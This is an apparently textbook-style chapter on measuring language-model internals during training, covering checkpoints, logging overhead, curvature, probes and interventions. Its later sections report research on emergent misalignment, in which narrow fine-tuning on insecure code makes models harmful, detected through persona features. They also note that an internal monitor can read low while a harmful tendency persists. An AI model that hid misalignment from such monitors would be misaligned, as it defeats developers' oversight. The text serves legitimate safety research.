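A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so 140 checkpoints need about 2 TB. If the developer also keeps Adam's two averages and a more precise copy of the weights, all at four bytes per number, the total is about 14 TB. Some releases use more than two bytes per weight. The repository for Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B*, for example, is 5.95 GB, so 140 copies would take 833 GB.

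Logged measurements take far less space than checkpoints. Ten measures at each of 32 layers, recorded every 100 steps for 143,000 steps, come to 457,600 numbers, or less than 2 MB. A researcher can also save the hidden states for a fixed set of inputs. Saving 10,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each takes 82 MB per layer at each step measured. The researcher can later run a new PCA or train a new probe on them, but cannot try new inputs or edit a hidden state to see how the output changes.

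Checkpoints allow all of these. Their main advantage is that researchers can use them to answer questions nobody had thought of during training. Researchers can also use them to correct mistakes. If massive activations turn out to have dominated a participation ratio, researchers can recompute it from the checkpoints without the affected tokens, which they couldn't do from the logged ratios alone. They can also apply new methods, such as crosscoders, to old checkpoints.

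This later analysis can take little compute. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses the 37 checkpoints from Ai2's retraining of OLMo 2 1B and 20 from Olmo 3 7B, and its main experiments took about six hours on an Apple graphics processor.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies how a student model can pick up a trait, such as a preference for dogs, from numbers generated by a teacher model. It uses checkpoints of Pythia-160M that had been public since 2023. Across eight checkpoints from step 75,000 to step 143,000, the effect peaked late in training and had weakened by the final checkpoint.

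## Taking measurements inside the training loop

Saving checkpoints more often takes a lot of storage. Saving one every 500 steps during the first stage of OLMo 2 7B's training would produce about 1,860 checkpoints, or 26 TB at two bytes per weight. Someone who controls the training run can instead measure the model while it trains and keep only the results.

### One measurement, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know, every 500 steps, how well a probe can read grammatical number from each layer and how many directions the hidden states vary along. Before training starts, the researcher sets aside a few thousand labelled prompts that the model won't train on, and uses the same ones for the whole run. At step 500, the code does the following:

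1. It finishes the weight update and holds back the next training batch.
2. It switches the model to evaluation mode and turns off the record-keeping that PyTorch needs to compute gradients.
3. It runs the prompts through the model. A hook on each layer copies the hidden state at the chosen token and moves the copy out of the GPU's memory.
4. It computes the summaries, such as the probe's accuracy and the participation ratio.
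5. It writes them to a log with the step number and deletes the hidden states.
6. It switches the model back to training mode and continues with the batch it held back.

Some tools avoid the extra pass through the model by reading values from the current training batch. *Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) presents a debugging tool that works this way and measures only quantities that need no additional model evaluations. This saves compute, but each reading comes from different examples, which adds noise. A probe would also need labels for the training text.

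Keeping the hidden states of only one token per prompt makes the data manageable. For 10,000 prompts in a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the copies take up 2.6 GB at two bytes per number. If the prompts were 512 tokens long and the hooks copied the hidden states of every token, the copies would take up 1.3 TB.

### How measuring can disturb training

A hook that only copies values doesn't change what the model computes. But other parts of the measurement code can affect training.

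Many models train with dropout, which switches off a random share of their units at each step. If the code leaves dropout on during a measurement, the same prompt produces different hidden states each time. If the code turns dropout off for the measurement and doesn't turn it back on, the model trains without it for the rest of the run, with no error message.

A less obvious problem is that measurement code can change the training run by drawing random numbers. A computer generates these in a fixed sequence, and each draw advances its position in the sequence. If the measurement code draws a random sample of prompts, the next dropout pattern will differ from the one in an unmeasured run. The model may end up just as good, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to compare the two runs or replay part of the training. The code can avoid this by saving the generator's state before the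 measurement and restoring it afterwards, or by using a separate generator. Each GPU has its own generator, so the code has to do this for all of them.

A measurement that computes gradients can also alter the next weight update, because PyTorch's `backward()` adds new gradients to any already stored, including those left over from the measurement.

Memory can also run out. Developers often choose a batch size that nearly fills the GPU's memory, leaving little room for measurements. A common mistake is to store hidden states without detaching them from PyTorch's record of how it computed them. This keeps the whole record in memory, and after enough measurements the program crashes.

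On a large run, a crash takes up far more time than a measurement. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 21.9 days of pretraining on 6,144 GPUs, with 103 recoveries from interruptions. A typical restart took about an hour, including the time to get back up to speed. In that hour, the run could have made 180 measurements of 20 seconds each.

To check whether measurements affect training, a researcher can train twice from the same seed for a few hundred steps, once with measurements and once without, using settings that make the computation exactly repeatable. If the measurements have no effect, the losses should be identical.

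### Models split across machines

The simplest way to train on several GPUs is to give each one a full copy of the model and part of the batch. Each GPU can then process its own share of the evaluation prompts. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so developers also split up the model itself, which complicates the use of hooks:

- With pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers. A hook on layer 20 only runs where that layer is, so the code has to collect the results from several places and match them up.
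- With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of a layer's weights. Depending on its position, a hook may see only part of the hidden state, or a partial sum that doesn't yet include the other GPUs' contributions.
- With fully sharded training, each GPU stores part of the weights and gets the rest from the others just before using them, so all the GPUs have to take part in every forward pass. If only one of them runs the evaluation prompts, it waits for weights that never arrive and the job hangs.

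PCA is easier to compute across machines than TwoNN. Each machine can add up its own hidden states and their products, and the code then combines the totals. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the covariance matrix takes 67 MB at four bytes per number, however many prompts there are. With TwoNN, a point's nearest neighbour may be on another machine, so the code usually has to gather all the hidden states.

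Measurement slows training more when it copies more data. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) introduces a tool that records how GPUs communicate during training. Recording only the timing and a description of each operation added less than 4% to training time, for models with 355 million to 1.5 billion weights on 8 to 64 GPUs. Copying the contents of the tensors as well added more time, and the overhead grew with model size and the amount of communication. The tool therefore makes full copying optional, for use in diagnosing specific problems.

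After a crash, training resumes from the last checkpoint, so any readings logged between that checkpoint and the crash describe updates that are not part of the final model's history. The logging code has to discard or mark those readings.

### What it costs

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) gives a simple formula for the average overhead of measuring every *q* steps:

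$$\text{overhead} = \frac{1}{q} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{measurement}}}{C_{\text{step}}}$$

where *C* is the cost of one measurement or one training step. If a step takes one second and a measurement takes 20 seconds, measuring every 500 steps adds 20/500, or 4%. Measuring every 50 steps adds 40%. Over the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run, that would be about 95 minutes in the first case and almost 16 hours in the second.

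This overhead includes only the time training spends waiting. If 15 of the 20 seconds go into a TwoNN estimate, the code can copy the hidden states to another processor and resume training while that processor computes the estimate. The overhead at 500 steps then drops from 4% to 1%, provided each estimate finishes before the next one starts.

Schneider and colleagues measured this extra running time in 2021 for Cockpit, a tool that tracks gradients, step sizes and curvature. They tested it on a small image classifier. On a step with a measurement, instruments that used only gradients added at most about 25% to the running time, and those based on the diagonal of the Hessian added less than 100%. Many instruments share computations, so one set added 140% when run together, compared with over 200% if run separately.

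Tracking everything every 64 steps did not greatly increase total training time, and tracking once per epoch added almost nothing. These figures are old and come from a small network, but they show how much the added time depends on the interval.

The overhead of newer tools varies widely, partly because they do different amounts of extra work. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a logger that records gradients during training so that researchers can later estimate which training examples influenced the model. The logger added about 2.6% overhead in one test. A rival method that needed a separate pass for some of its statistics added 148%. On two GPUs, a simpler version of the logger had no measurable overhead, although the timings were noisy.

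*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) puts the overhead of monitoring a model's internals throughout reinforcement learning at about 9%. Reflection AI's health checks on a model training on about 6,000 GPUs initially added 15 seconds to each step they measured, and later added 1 second. A 15-second pause on that many GPUs uses about 25 GPU-hours.

Small models can have a high relative overhead because their training steps are short. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measured how well the hidden states of a tiny transformer separated different classes, using up to 1,500 test examples. Measuring every 100 steps added about 41% to training time, and measuring every 500 steps added 8%. By the formula above, each measurement took as long as about 41 training steps. The paper also reports a shorter time for one measurement, which would reduce the 41% overhead to about 25%.

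The interval between measurements can vary during training. In one of Schneider and colleagues' runs, the loss, the gradient size and the distance from the initial weights hardly changed for about the first 100 steps, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian clearly fell. A tool that took its first reading at step 500 would have missed this. Schneider and colleagues suggest spacing measurements logarithmically, as Pythia's developers did with the early checkpoints.

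### Measuring curvature

The Hessian describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. When an eigenvalue is large, the loss curves sharply in that direction, and even a small step can overshoot the minimum.

For a model with *N* weights, the Hessian has *N*² entries. Even for 1.6 million weights, storing it would take about 10 TB. But a program can multiply it by a vector *v* without ever building it:

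$$Hv = \nabla_\theta \left(\nabla_\theta L \cdot v\right)$$

Here *L* is the loss and *θ* the weights. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with *v*, and differentiates the result. Schneider and colleagues estimate that each Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as one gradient.

Lanczos iteration uses these products to estimate the largest eigenvalues. It starts with a random vector *q*₁ of length 1 and multiplies it by *H*. It then subtracts the part of the result that lies along the vectors it already has, and rescales what remains to length 1 to get the next vector. Each round satisfies

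$$Hq_j = \beta_{j-1}q_{j-1} + \alpha_j q_j + \beta_j q_{j+1}$$

where *α* and *β* are ordinary numbers. After *k* rounds, they form a small *k* × *k* matrix with the *α* values on its diagonal and the *β* values beside them. The largest eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of the Hessian.

Suppose a model had three weights, with curvatures of 10, 2 and 0 along them. Starting from the direction (1, 1, 1), the first product gives *α*₁ = 4, the average curvature. After the second product, the small matrix is

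$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 6.57 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its largest eigenvalue is 9.8, already close to 10. Real models need more rounds. With 30 products of two seconds each, one reading would take a minute, or 12% of the training time if steps take one second and the interval is 500 steps.

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of all its eigenvalues, so adding up the ten largest gives only part of it. Programs usually estimate the trace by averaging *v* · *Hv* over several random vectors *v* whose entries are each 1 or −1.

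Lanczos iteration is difficult to use on large language models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain that it can need hundreds of rounds and may fail to converge. The fast attention code used to train modern models also typically doesn't support second derivatives. Most studies have therefore used models with only about 10 million weights.

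Their alternative is to find out how large a step the model can take before its loss goes up. If *η*<sub>c</sub> is the smallest learning rate at which the next update would increase the loss, they define the critical sharpness as

$$\lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}$$

If the loss is 5*θ*², the curvature is 10 and the slope is 10*θ*. A learning rate of 0.2 moves the weight from *θ* to −*θ*, where the loss is the same, and any larger rate increases the loss. The critical sharpness is therefore 2/0.2 = 10, which equals the curvature.

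The program finds this learning rate by doubling or halving a guess until it has one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then repeatedly halving the interval between them. Each measurement after the first usually takes five or six forward passes, about as much computation as two training steps.

Critical sharpness measures curvature in the direction of the update, which may not be the direction of greatest curvature. In one small test, the largest eigenvalue rose gradually from early in training, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. A researcher would therefore date a change differently depending on which measure they used.

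Researchers can also compute curvature after training. Kalra and colleagues did so with public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports the largest Hessian eigenvalue at successive checkpoints of Pythia-14M.

### Training a probe alongside the model

A probe also needs training, and the model's hidden states keep changing while the probe learns. A researcher can load a fixed probe, fit a new one at every measurement, or use an online probe, which is updated continuously as the model trains.

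At each step, an online probe receives hidden states from the model, predicts their labels and updates its own weights. The code has to stop the gradient between the two:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{stopgrad}(h) + b\right)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The stopgrad function returns *h* unchanged but blocks gradients from passing back into the model, so the probe's error changes only *W* and *b*. Without stopgrad, the error would also train the model to make the labelled property easier to read.

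Training the probe takes little compute. A probe that maps 4,096 numbers to one of 45 part-of-speech tags has about 184,000 weights, a tiny fraction of what a large model has. Getting labels is harder, because ordinary web text doesn't have any. The researcher can either label some of the training text automatically or run a separate labelled set through the model, which takes an extra forward pass for every probe update.

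Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with plural subjects on the right and singular ones on the left. Over the next 1,000 steps, training rotates these states by a quarter turn, so plural subjects end up at the top. A fixed probe that separates left from right drops to chance, although the information is as easy to read as before. A refitted probe scores perfectly at every step. An online probe lags behind the rotation, and its accuracy may dip if it learns too slowly.

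An online probe also starts out untrained, so its low scores at first may reflect the state of the probe more than that of the model. When a score changes sharply, the researcher can fit a new probe to the current hidden states. If the new probe does well, those states contain the information, even if the online probe scores poorly.

### What TRACE measured

TRACE, by Aljaafari and colleagues, combines several of these measurements in one package with four modules. The first runs probes for parts of speech and for semantic roles, such as who performs an action. The second estimates intrinsic dimension, and the third uses Lanczos iteration to track the curvature of the loss. The fourth checks the model's predictions by category, so it can detect when the model predicts a noun where one belongs but picks the wrong noun.

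The demonstration uses artificial sentences generated by a companion program called ABSynth. ABSynth builds each sentence from a template and records the role of each word, so the labels are exact and require no manual annotation. A typical sentence is "noun139 transitive_verb8s noun40 preposition4 location2", where *noun139* is the agent, *noun40* is the patient (the thing acted on) and *location2* is the location.

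They trained the two-layer model on a single GPU with all four modules switched on, taking measurements every 500 steps. The probes' confidence in core roles, such as agent and action, rose early and then settled. Their confidence in location and other secondary roles rose later and fluctuated more. The average intrinsic dimension of the two layers was 18 at step 500, 12 at step 2,000, 16 at step 5,000, 25 at step 10,000 and 23 at step 25,000. The trace of the Hessian peaked early and then mostly declined, with isolated spikes, including one around step 55,000.

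Aljaafari and colleagues interpret these results as signs of a single process in which the model first compresses its representations too much, then reorganizes them and moves from memorization to abstraction. Their evidence is that dips in probe confidence coincide with changes in dimension and curvature, and that dimension tends to rise when the trace falls.

### Testing the interpretation

The preprint gives three different configurations, so it is unclear which training run produced these numbers. All three configurations use batches of 128 sentences.

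| | Main text | Appendix on the experimental setup | Appendix with the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Stated length | 70,000 steps | 500 epochs | 30 epochs |
| Length in steps | 70,000 | About 98,000 | About 5,900 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The worked example's table of intrinsic dimensions extends to step 25,000, but a run with the example's stated settings would have ended before step 6,000. The results probably come from one of the longer runs.

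A change in curvature can reflect the optimizer's settings as well as a change in what the model has learned. Kalra and colleagues found that, in small language models, the version of sharpness relevant to the Adam optimizer closely followed the learning-rate schedule, falling while the rate rose, staying level while it was constant, and rising when it fell. They also note that the evidence linking flat regions of the loss to better generalization is mixed. Falling curvature alone is therefore weak evidence that TRACE's model had stopped memorizing. Comparing its accuracy on training and held-out sentences would be a more direct test.

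The probe results have a different problem, because Aljaafari and colleagues loaded ready-made probes, with one file per layer in the sample configuration. If they used the same probes at every step, confidence could have dipped just because the hidden states rotated, as in the example above. Rotation would also fit their finding that probe confidence fluctuated while the model's own predictions of the core roles stayed accurate, which they interpret as continuing refinement inside the model. Refitting the probes at a few of the dips would help to decide between the two explanations.

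ABSynth picks words from pools specific to each role and places them in positions set by the template, so a probe could identify many roles from the word and its position alone. Probing an untrained copy of the model would show how much these clues help, but Aljaafari and colleagues report neither this baseline nor a control task. The order in which roles emerge during training also depends on the measure. Patient is one of the early roles in the probe results, but one of the slower ones when measured by the model's output accuracy.

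The dimension estimates probably reflect some change in the hidden states. With 1,000 independent points, the standard error of a TwoNN estimate near 25 would be about 0.8, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a rise from 12 to 25. With 100 points, the standard error would be 2.5, enough to account for the later drop from 25 to 23. Aljaafari and colleagues don't report how many points they used or which tokens the points came from. The tokens matter because, in a model that reads from left to right, sentences that start with the same word have the same hidden state at the first token, and TwoNN can't handle duplicates. Averaging the two layers' estimates also makes it impossible to tell how each layer changed, since an average of 18 could come from 18 and 18 or from 10 and 26.

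Schulte and Rügamer's work on neighbour distances shows that a rise in estimated dimension may not reflect a real increase. Even if it does, the dimension estimates alone can't support calling the rise a move towards "more complex linguistic understanding".

Coinciding curves are also weak evidence, because curves with many turns often line up by chance. A run of 70,000 steps with a reading every 500 steps has 140 readings. Suppose the probe curve has ten well-separated turning points, and a curvature spike counts as coinciding with one if it falls within two readings of it. Then 50 of the 140 readings count as matches, so a spike at a random time has about a 36% chance of coinciding with a turning point.

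Even a match too close to be chance doesn't establish a shared cause. Aljaafari and colleagues describe the measures as independent and treat their agreement as validation. But all the measures come from the same model at the same steps, and the probes and dimension estimates also use the same kind of data. Nearly everything about a model changes early in training, so it would be surprising if the measures didn't change at similar times.

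Repeating the run with different seeds would be a better test. If the dimension changed direction at step 2,000 in one run and step 4,000 in another, and the curvature spike moved with it, a link would be much more plausible. To test for a cause, a researcher could change the learning rate partway through and see which measures change.

### Live readings and saved weights

Aljaafari and colleagues call their measurements lightweight but don't report running times with and without them. The relative overhead could be substantial for a tiny model with Lanczos iteration switched on. They also don't compare the live readings with an analysis of checkpoints, though this would have been easy. Their model has roughly 1.6 million weights with separate input and output embeddings, so a checkpoint is about 6.4 MB at four bytes per weight. Saving one at each of the 140 readings would need under 1 GB.

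The same dimensions, curvatures and probe scores could have been computed from saved checkpoints, so the demonstration doesn't show that live measurement reveals anything more. Live measurement saves storage, but this only matters for much larger models or much shorter intervals between measurements.

The main drawback of live measurement is that anything the code didn't measure is lost unless someone also saved the weights. With only TRACE's logs, for example, nobody could later test whether the spike at step 55,000 affected an ability that the labels didn't cover.

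Researchers can reduce this risk by logging often, saving checkpoints at longer intervals, and keeping a rolling set of recent weights. For example, the code could save a copy every 100 steps and delete it 1,000 steps later unless a reading has jumped in the meantime. The researcher would then still have the weights from just before the jump. For a model with 7 billion weights, ten copies need about 140 GB. This method only works for changes that affect something the code already measures.

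## Using internal measurements to change a training run

Someone with only a finished model can edit it but can't change how it developed. With access to the training run, a researcher can also stop it early, replace some of the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or interfere with a representation while it is forming. Only early stopping requires having the measurement while the run is still going, because the researcher can make the other changes later by restarting from a saved checkpoint.

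### Stopping early

Developers stop training early mainly to prevent overfitting. They usually set aside some labelled examples as a validation set and stop when the loss on those examples no longer falls. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) notes that a small validation set gives a noisy estimate of the loss, which can lead to stopping at the wrong time, while a large one leaves less data for training. An internal signal that needed no held-out examples would avoid this trade-off.

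To use such a signal, the developer needs a rule. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) gives one for stopping training, with three settings: a burn-in period, a patience and a threshold. After the burn-in, the program keeps a reference reading and replaces it whenever a new reading is lower by more than the threshold. Training stops when the number of epochs since the reference was last set reaches the patience. For example, suppose the burn-in is 10 epochs, the patience is 5, the threshold is 0.1, and the readings from epoch 10 onwards are 2.0, 1.6, 1.4, 1.35, 1.38, 1.33, 1.36 and 1.34. The reference is set to 1.4 at epoch 12 and stays there because no later reading is below 1.3, so training stops at epoch 17.

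A fair test has to fix settings such as the burn-in period and patience before training starts. Trying 20 burn-in periods with 20 patience values gives 400 rules, and the best of them will owe some of its success to luck. The test also needs several seeds and a comparison with validation loss in which both methods get the same total amount of labelled data. A third method that stops every run at the same epoch would help too, because a signal that always triggers at about epoch 30 is no more useful than a fixed rule to stop there.

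Aljaafari and colleagues list early stopping as a feature of TRACE, but they also pose it as a research question, asking whether "representation convergence" can inform the decision to stop. They report no test. Their measurements suggest that early stopping based on intrinsic dimension would be difficult, because the value oscillated between 17 and 25 for much of the run. A rule that stopped training once the value settled might never take effect, and one that used the lowest value in their table would end the run at step 2,000, well before the model had learned the core semantic roles at around step 10,000.

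Wu and colleagues tested their rule on small image classifiers. At the end of each epoch, they computed how strongly each pair of neurons' activations correlated across the training images. They left out the strongest set of connections that links all the neurons without forming a loop, and sorted the strengths of the rest. Their main signal is the total difference between this sorted list and the previous epoch's, which shrinks as the correlations stop changing.

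They ran 100 trials for each method. The table compares their main signal with validation loss. For the CIFAR datasets, it gives the results for the fully connected layers.

| Dataset | Data for the baseline (training / validation) | Difference in stopping epoch | Difference in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% of the data | 5% / 5% | −3.0 | +1.6 |
| MNIST, 10% of the data | 9% / 1% | −3.0 | −0.7 |
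| Fashion-MNIST, 10% of the data | 5% / 5% | −3.3 | +0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% of the data | 9% / 1% | −3.8 | −1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% / 10% | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% / 10% | −0.3 | +1.2 |

The internal signal always stopped training earlier than validation loss did, but its advantage in accuracy depended on how much data the baseline held out for validation. The internal signal did better when the baseline held out half of its data, but worse when the baseline held out only a tenth of the reduced MNIST and Fashion-MNIST data, although Wu and colleagues describe the trends as similar. On MNIST, changing the split from 5% training and 5% validation to 9% and 1% raised last-epoch accuracy from 92.8% to 94.9%, a larger gain than the internal signal's best in the table. The internal signal's gains on CIFAR could also come from training on the 10% of images that the baseline held out.

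These figures are averages over many combinations of burn-in and patience. Averaging avoids picking the most favorable combination, but it doesn't show how well a single rule chosen in advance would work on a new dataset. Whether the method is faster than computing validation loss depends on where the validation images are stored. The method took 1.22 seconds per epoch, compared with 1.58 for validation loss, but validation loss took only 1.05 when the images were already in GPU memory.

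The choice of baseline also matters, because an internal signal that beats one version of validation-based stopping may lose to another. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares ways of using validation data to stop training and to choose a checkpoint. Which one works best depends on the training loss, the metric the developer cares about and the stopping procedure. Even monitoring that metric directly doesn't guarantee a good stopping point.

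For language models, the evidence on intrinsic dimension is mixed. Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that it correlated with validation performance on question-answering datasets, so it could help to choose a final checkpoint. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this correlation generally did not hold for the models and datasets it covers. Intrinsic dimension usually rose during fine-tuning, but it sometimes fell when validation accuracy improved greatly. In the conversation-tracking task in *Less is More*, it fell as accuracy improved. A developer writing a stopping rule would have to know in advance whether a rise or a fall meant progress, and that seems to vary between tasks.

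### Intervening while a structure forms

Removing a component from a finished model tests whether the model depends on it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, the test does not show that an ability developed because the component formed.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, compare some structures in a model to the human tailbone. A model may develop one early and stop using it, yet still perform badly when a researcher removes it, because other parts of the network have adapted to its presence. A model might also need a structure to learn something but not afterwards, so removing it after training would have no effect. To find out whether a structure is needed for learning, a researcher has to train a model in which it can't form properly.

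Chen and colleagues used internal measurements to change the training of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Each of its layers has several attention heads, which control how much each token draws on the others. Some heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In ordinary training, this specialization appeared abruptly. Shortly afterwards, accuracy improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

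To test whether the improvement depended on the specialized heads, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *L*<sub>words</sub> is the usual loss, the sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and *γ* is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive *λ* penalizes attention between linked words and a negative one rewards it. Chen and colleagues trained models with three random seeds for each condition. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, including the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned the models.

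| Grammatical attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Suppressing grammatical attention throughout training lowered the BLiMP score from 0.74 to 0.67 and prevented the sharp improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for complex grammar. Their experiment provides stronger evidence than removing heads from a finished model, but "necessary" goes too far. Guessing would score 0.50, so the models still learned some grammar without this attention, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty also discourages the model from using words that are helpful for other reasons. For instance, a verb's object is a good clue to the verb, and losing such clues could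 explain part of the drop in score.

The effect also depended on timing, which editing the finished model could not have revealed. Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, but the researchers chose that duration because it gave the best result, and the benefits were no longer significant after longer training. Around step 6,000, models under suppression began to improve using a different strategy. The grammatical heads still formed if the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, but lifting it during the change left models worse on every measure than lifting it earlier or later.

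An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model copy what came next. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once in a text, the head raises the probability of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Olsson and colleagues observed in 2022 that these heads form suddenly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as in-context learning improves. They hypothesized that the heads drive a wide range of in-context learning.

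Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing much of the incentive to copy. They trained two models with 1 billion weights each for 19,900 steps, using Pythia's settings. For one model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

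The change greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, scored 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens were excluded. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 attention heads passed a high threshold for matching earlier text at some point in training, compared with one in the altered model.

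Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five examples with other countries. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. With examples chosen to prevent this, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the altered one 22.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time.

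This is good evidence that these abilities don't require many induction heads to form suddenly, but weaker evidence that models can do without induction heads altogether, because some copying remained. A stricter version, which also excluded near-repetitions, reduced copying further but did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of the 24 standard tasks where the two differed significantly. The main results come from one seed per condition, though two more seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

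Researchers can also help a structure to form and see whether learning speeds up. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) does this for small transformers on artificial tasks whose ideal attention pattern is known. In one task, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but converged in under 1,000 when the training code biased its attention towards that pattern. The slow part was evidently finding the pattern. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model simple enough to summarize with 19 quantities. When training could change only the three that make up the induction head, the head still emerged, slightly sooner than usual, so it can form without changes to the other 16.

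Chen et al. and Şahin et al. both measured saved checkpoints. Their experiments required control over the loss during training, but not live measurement.

### Persona features and persona vectors

Internal measurements might also warn developers that training is having an unwanted effect. A much-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations.

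In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of this misalignment inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the hidden states to see which changed the model's behaviour.

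The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text about morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it reduced harmful answers from the fine-tuned models. Its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, but this is a weaker test of detection than it seems because the researchers had selected the feature using many of the same models.

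The result most relevant to monitoring comes from fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples, with varying proportions of good and bad ones. Harmful answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The persona feature's activation was already substantially higher with 5% bad examples (300), when the models' misalignment score was still 0%.

"Early" here refers to the share of bad data. Wang and colleagues compared separate models after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how many training steps of warning a developer would get. A rise in a model that scores 0% could also count as a false alarm, although it did correctly indicate that the data contained bad examples, which a developer could then look for. To use the feature as an alarm, a developer would have to choose a threshold and test it on new fine-tuning runs, including harmless ones.

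Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment with more training. A model fine-tuned on insecure code gave almost no harmful answers after 35 training steps on secure code, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. The extra training didn't use the persona feature, so a developer who noticed the problem through ordinary testing could do the same.

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, are simpler to compute. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and automatically collects hidden states from two contrasting groups. The vector is the difference between their averages:

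$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contrast}}$$

Projecting a new hidden state onto *v* measures the trait, and subtracting a multiple of *v* while the model is running suppresses it. The textbook suggests using this subtraction to counter unwanted changes from fine-tuning. The subtraction doesn't change the weights, so it has to be applied every time the model runs.

A developer could compute a persona vector before fine-tuning and measure the model's activations along it every few steps. Like a fixed probe, the vector could become less reliable if training rotates the hidden states. Wang and colleagues expected this to be a minor problem because their fine-tuning was brief, but they suggest that longer training might require crosscoders.

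Later work supports the link between personas and misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for those most connected to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Developers might use such a search to decide what to filter, but they would have to train on the filtered text to learn whether filtering helps.

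*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists, so they are not chosen to fit the outcome. It also compares them with an equal number of random directions, and criticizes earlier work for relying on similarities between successive checkpoints without such a baseline. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests tracking persona measures throughout fine-tuning as a next step, along with matched runs on harmless data to show how much the measures would change when nothing is wrong.

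### Measurements as training targets

Training a model to improve an internal measurement can make the model worse, even when the measurement seems to track something desirable. When Chen and colleagues rewarded grammatical attention, the structure they were measuring became stronger, but the BLiMP score did not change, and the GLUE score and the loss got worse.

The same can happen with a probe. Suppose a developer adds a term to the loss that rewards a high probability *P* from a logistic probe with weights *w*. For a reward of *λ* ln *P*, the extra push on a hidden state is

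$$\lambda (1 - P)\, w$$

This push depends only on the probe's direction and current confidence. Training can satisfy it by shifting hidden states along *w*, whether or not later layers use the information. If the developer instead penalizes a feature linked to harmful behaviour, the feature's reading would be low whether training removed the tendency or left it intact along a direction the feature doesn't cover.

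Geometric measures have similar loopholes. A model could raise its participation ratio just by adding noise.

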